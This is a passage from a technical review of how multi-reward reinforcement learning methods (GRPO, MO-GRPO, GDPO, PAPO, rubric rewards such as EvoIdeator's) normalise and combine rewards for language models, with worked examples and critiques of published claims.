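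MO-GRPO had the highest win rate in all five translation comparisons, three into Japanese and two into Chinese. GRPO did less badly with some other models and beat the starting model in three of the five comparisons. A smaller weight on readability might have prevented the failure, but a developer would have to find that weight by trial and error. MO-GRPO avoids this search because multiplying a reward by any positive number doesn't change the advantages it computes.

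Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no natural unit, so combining rewards requires choosing one. MO-GRPO uses the spread of each reward's scores within a group. This choice determines how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another, but one standard deviation of readability may not matter as much to a translation's readers as one standard deviation of accuracy.

### What GDPO adds and how it performed

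GDPO normalises each reward as MO-GRPO does, then adds the results together, using any weights the developer has chosen. It then normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, which stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues report that training occasionally failed without this step. *CorrGRPO* (2026) analyses a variant of the step that accounts for correlations between rewards, and finds that it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same positive factor, which changes the size of an update but not the order of the answers.

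Liu and colleagues also overstate the benefit of GDPO in one example. Three answers each have a total reward of 1, because the first two meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0, and they expect GDPO to do better. But the normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel exactly if the weights are equal.

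The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the first, models learned to call external tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the required format. In the second, they solved competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the third, they wrote code, with separate rewards for passing tests, for length and for being free of bugs. The table gives selected results. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

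| Model and test | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calls | Average accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Correct answers | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, CodeContests, three rewards | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
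| | Programs with bugs | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Liu and colleagues say that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO". That holds for length in the mathematics experiments, where GDPO's models exceeded the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons. But their accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four. On AIME, training with either method made all three models less accurate, so some of the shortening reduced the number of correct answers.

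GRPO without the division also distinguishes totals of 1 and 2, but restoring this distinction was not enough for the model to learn the format in the tool-calling experiment. The model got the format right 0% of the time, although it earned about as much correctness reward as the model trained with GDPO.

The range of the rewards may matter more. In that experiment, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so normalising them separately probably gave format more influence. Running GRPO with a suitably larger weight on format would help show how much of GDPO's gain came from reweighting.

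Some later results also favour separate normalisation. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared it with adding the rewards before normalising, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and keeping the prompts, answers and other settings the same. With separate normalisation, the model reached 73.0% on a set of school mathematics problems and stayed near its peak, whereas the model trained with the rewards added first peaked early and then declined.

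GDPO still produces one number per answer. *DVAO* (2026) describes it as combining advantages instead of rewards, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists it among methods that reduce several rewards to a scalar objective. The same paper puts GAPO in a different category because GAPO calculates how each reward would change the model's parameters, then combines those changes instead of the rewards. This requires a separate pass through the network for every reward, and GAPO must still produce a single update.

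### Exchange rates that change during training

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem. Eight are correct, and one of those eight is the only answer that exceeds the length limit. Both rewards have a weight of 1.

| Type of answer | Number | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | 2 | +1.10 | +1.22 |
| Wrong and short | 8 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
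| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GRPO treats the long correct answer and the short wrong ones alike, as the equal weights imply. GDPO penalises the long correct answer almost four times as heavily as a short wrong one, because it divides each reward by that reward's standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.25 for length, since 15 of the 16 answers met the limit, and 0.52 for correctness, so the division magnifies the one length violation more than it magnifies a wrong answer.

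If eight answers had exceeded the limit, the two rewards would have had the same standard deviation and equal influence. How much length counts relative to correctness therefore depends on how often the model currently succeeds at each, and it changes as the model learns. This may help explain why the models trained with GDPO kept so closely to the length limit.

*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the term "advantage priority inversion" for this kind of reversal, in which a secondary reward overturns the preference set by the main one. Its method, PAPO, shrinks a secondary advantage when it conflicts with the main advantage, by an amount that depends on their relative sizes.

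Adding the rewards first has a different weakness. When the main reward is the same for every answer to a problem, giving another reward a small weight doesn't reduce its influence. Suppose a developer gives format a weight of 0.01 because it hardly matters. On a hard problem, all eight answers are wrong and four have the right format, so the totals are 0 and 0.01. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives advantages of about −0.94 and +0.94, the same as if four answers had been correct and four wrong.

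*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a related case in which language-model agents earned a small extra reward for getting better at predicting their next observation. The normalisation cancelled the reward's small coefficient and scaled the signal up to full size. GDPO handles this case better if the developer applies the weights after normalising, because the format advantages then stay at about 0.01 before the batch step.

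GDPO would divide by zero when a reward doesn't vary. Implementations such as the one in *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to modify molecules, avoid this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation.

### Making one reward depend on another

Liu and colleagues tried to make a model prioritize correctness by lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Even at 0.75, a long correct answer scores higher than a short wrong one, 1 point against 0.75. But weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. Although the total reward ranked correctness above length, training still favored the length reward, which was easier to obtain.

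The researchers got better results when they gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a short correct answer earned 2, a long correct answer 1 and any wrong answer 0. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%, and the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%.

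The conditional reward is still a scalar, but it isn't a weighted sum of correctness and length, so the earlier difficulty came partly from adding the two together. A drawback of the condition is that a model gets no reward for brevity on problems it never solves.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, also recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. It records four attempts to normalise each reward separately, none of which beat a baseline that conditioned secondary rewards on correctness. It attributes this to the separate normalisation diluting the correctness signal. The logs are weak evidence against GDPO because one run became unstable, another ran out of memory, and they expand "GDPO" differently from NVIDIA's paper.

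### What the TRL library does by default

Hugging Face maintains TRL, a library for training language models. The *GRPO Trainer* documentation describes how TRL handled rewards in 2026, when version 1.6.0 was the latest stable release. A reward function receives a batch of prompts and answers and must return a list of floats, one per answer. A developer can instead supply a reward model, which TRL loads with a single output.

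Gym's `step` function returns one combined reward, but TRL accepts several reward functions and keeps their results separate until the trainer combines them. A reward function can return `None` for prompts it doesn't apply to, for example if it checks mathematics and the prompt asks for code.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `reward_weights` | 1.0 for every function | Sets each reward's weight |
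| `multi_objective_aggregation` | `sum_then_normalize` | Adds the weighted rewards before normalising |
| `scale_rewards` | `group` | Divides by the standard deviation of the answers to one prompt |
| `num_generations` | 8 | Sets the number of answers per prompt |

These defaults reproduce the calculation that Liu and colleagues criticise. A developer can switch to GDPO by changing the second setting to `normalize_then_sum`, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index* when version 1.10.0 was the latest stable release. Liu and colleagues also provide versions of GDPO for two other training libraries, verl and NeMo-RL.

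As in MO-Gymnasium, the effect of a weight depends on the units of the reward. The first example reward function in the *GRPO Trainer* documentation returns the number of tokens in an answer, and a later example returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A developer who used both with the default weights would make one extra token worth as much as a correct answer.

The library logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function and of the weighted total during training, so a developer can see whether readability is rising while accuracy falls, or whether one reward varies far more than the others. The averages don't show how the rewards combine in individual answers. If correctness and format both average 0.5, half of the answers may meet both criteria, or every answer may meet exactly one.

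With `scale_rewards` off, TRL skips the division by the standard deviation. Hugging Face warns that the size of the updates then depends on the scale of the rewards. A developer who wants correctness to count twice as much can double that reward, but doubling every reward also doubles every advantage.

### How laboratories describe their mixtures

In 2023, Meta trained Llama 2 with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and switched between them. Switching lets a developer apply different standards to different answers without adding the rewards together, but each answer still receives one score.

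DeepSeek summed several rewards when it trained DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, the main stage of reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, plus a reward for keeping to one language. A later stage trained the model to be helpful and harmless. Hugging Face's example script for reproducing the mathematical stages has one reward function for accuracy and one for format. The script sets no weights, so TRL would count the two equally, but DeepSeek may have used different weights.

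Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek stopped dividing by the standard deviation for a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, partly because the division makes a question's influence depend on its difficulty.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, summarises the mixtures behind several other models from 2025:

| Model | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Automatic checks, a learned reward model, and a length reward with an explicit weight |
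| GLM-4.5V | One reward system that covers several domains |
| QwQ | Automatic checks for mathematics and code, combined with reward models over several stages |

The survey also relays a finding from one training report that a weak reward for a single skill can disrupt training in other areas.

To work out a model's trade-offs, an outsider would need to know the rewards, their weights, the scale and spread of each reward, and the order in which the laboratory added and normalised them. As the 16-answer example shows, two laboratories could publish the same rewards and weights and still penalise a long correct answer very differently. The balance between rewards can also change from one training stage to the next, so the final model may not reflect the weights from any single stage.

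### Rubrics

A program cannot check the answers to many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a research proposal. Developers can instead write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model grade each answer against it.

*STAGE* (2026) compares its own method with two baselines that turn a 15-item rubric into a reward. In one, the grader considers all 15 criteria and gives a single score from 1 to 5. In the other, the grader scores each criterion separately, and the program averages the 15 scores with equal weight.

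With a single score, the grader decides how to weigh the criteria, and its weights may vary from one answer to the next. Separate scores let anyone read and change the weights, but equal weights can be a poor choice. Suppose there are 15 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, and one of them is safety. An answer that scores 1 for safety and 5 for everything else averages 4.73, which is higher than the 4.67 average of a safe answer with ten 5s and five 4s. Equal weights also count the same quality several times if several criteria measure nearly the same thing, such as clarity and readability.

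### EvoIdeator's "lexicographic" reward

Giving some criteria priority over others could solve the safety problem. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter language model to write research proposals and says its reward imposes "a strict hierarchy". A judge marks each proposal 0 or 1 on nine criteria. The five primary criteria are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, the research problem, risks and method. The four secondary criteria are layout, writing, innovation and length.

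If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 7 |
| 1 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 5 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones earns 7, while a perfect proposal earns 5. If the first proposal also met a fourth primary criterion, its reward would fall from 7 to 4. This is the opposite of a strict hierarchy. The error doesn't appear to be a misprint, because the paper's explanation of the two cases matches the formula, though the training code could differ from both.

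The flaw may have had little effect on first drafts. In the paper's tests, 3% of the trained model's first drafts met the criterion for risks and 6% met the one for the research problem. A draft that meets four of the five primary criteria must meet at least one of these two, so at most 9% of first drafts could have met four. The rest would have fallen under the second rule, which counts all nine criteria equally. A different judge graded the proposals during training, so the share may have been different there.

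The paper presents the model's weaker scores for innovation and length as the expected result of prioritising scientific rigour. But the trained model's revised proposals scored lower than the starting model's only on length (0.18 against 0.33). They scored higher on innovation (0.47 against 0.41), though that difference is well within the margin of error. The formula contains no hierarchy, and these results would be hard to attribute to one even if it did.

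The mistake is in this particular formula, because another simple scalar could have imposed the intended order. If each primary criterion counted 5 points and each secondary criterion 1 point, all four secondary criteria would be worth less than one primary criterion. A proposal that met three primary and four secondary criteria would score 19, one that met four primary criteria and no secondary ones would score 20, and a perfect proposal would score 29.

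The model still receives feedback on individual criteria through written comments. For each criterion a proposal fails, the judge identifies the faulty passage, describes the problem and suggests a correction. The model then uses these comments to revise the proposal. In the experiments, models that received comments improved their proposals on revision, with or without reinforcement learning, while models that had to correct themselves without comments did not.

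Unlike a total score, the comments can include instructions to keep the method and rewrite the section on risks. The update to the model's parameters is less specific because EvoIdeator adds up the rewards for the first draft and its revisions, subtracts the group average, and applies the resulting advantage to every token in all of the drafts. If a proposal has an excellent method but a low total, the update makes the description of the method less probable, along with the rest of the proposal.
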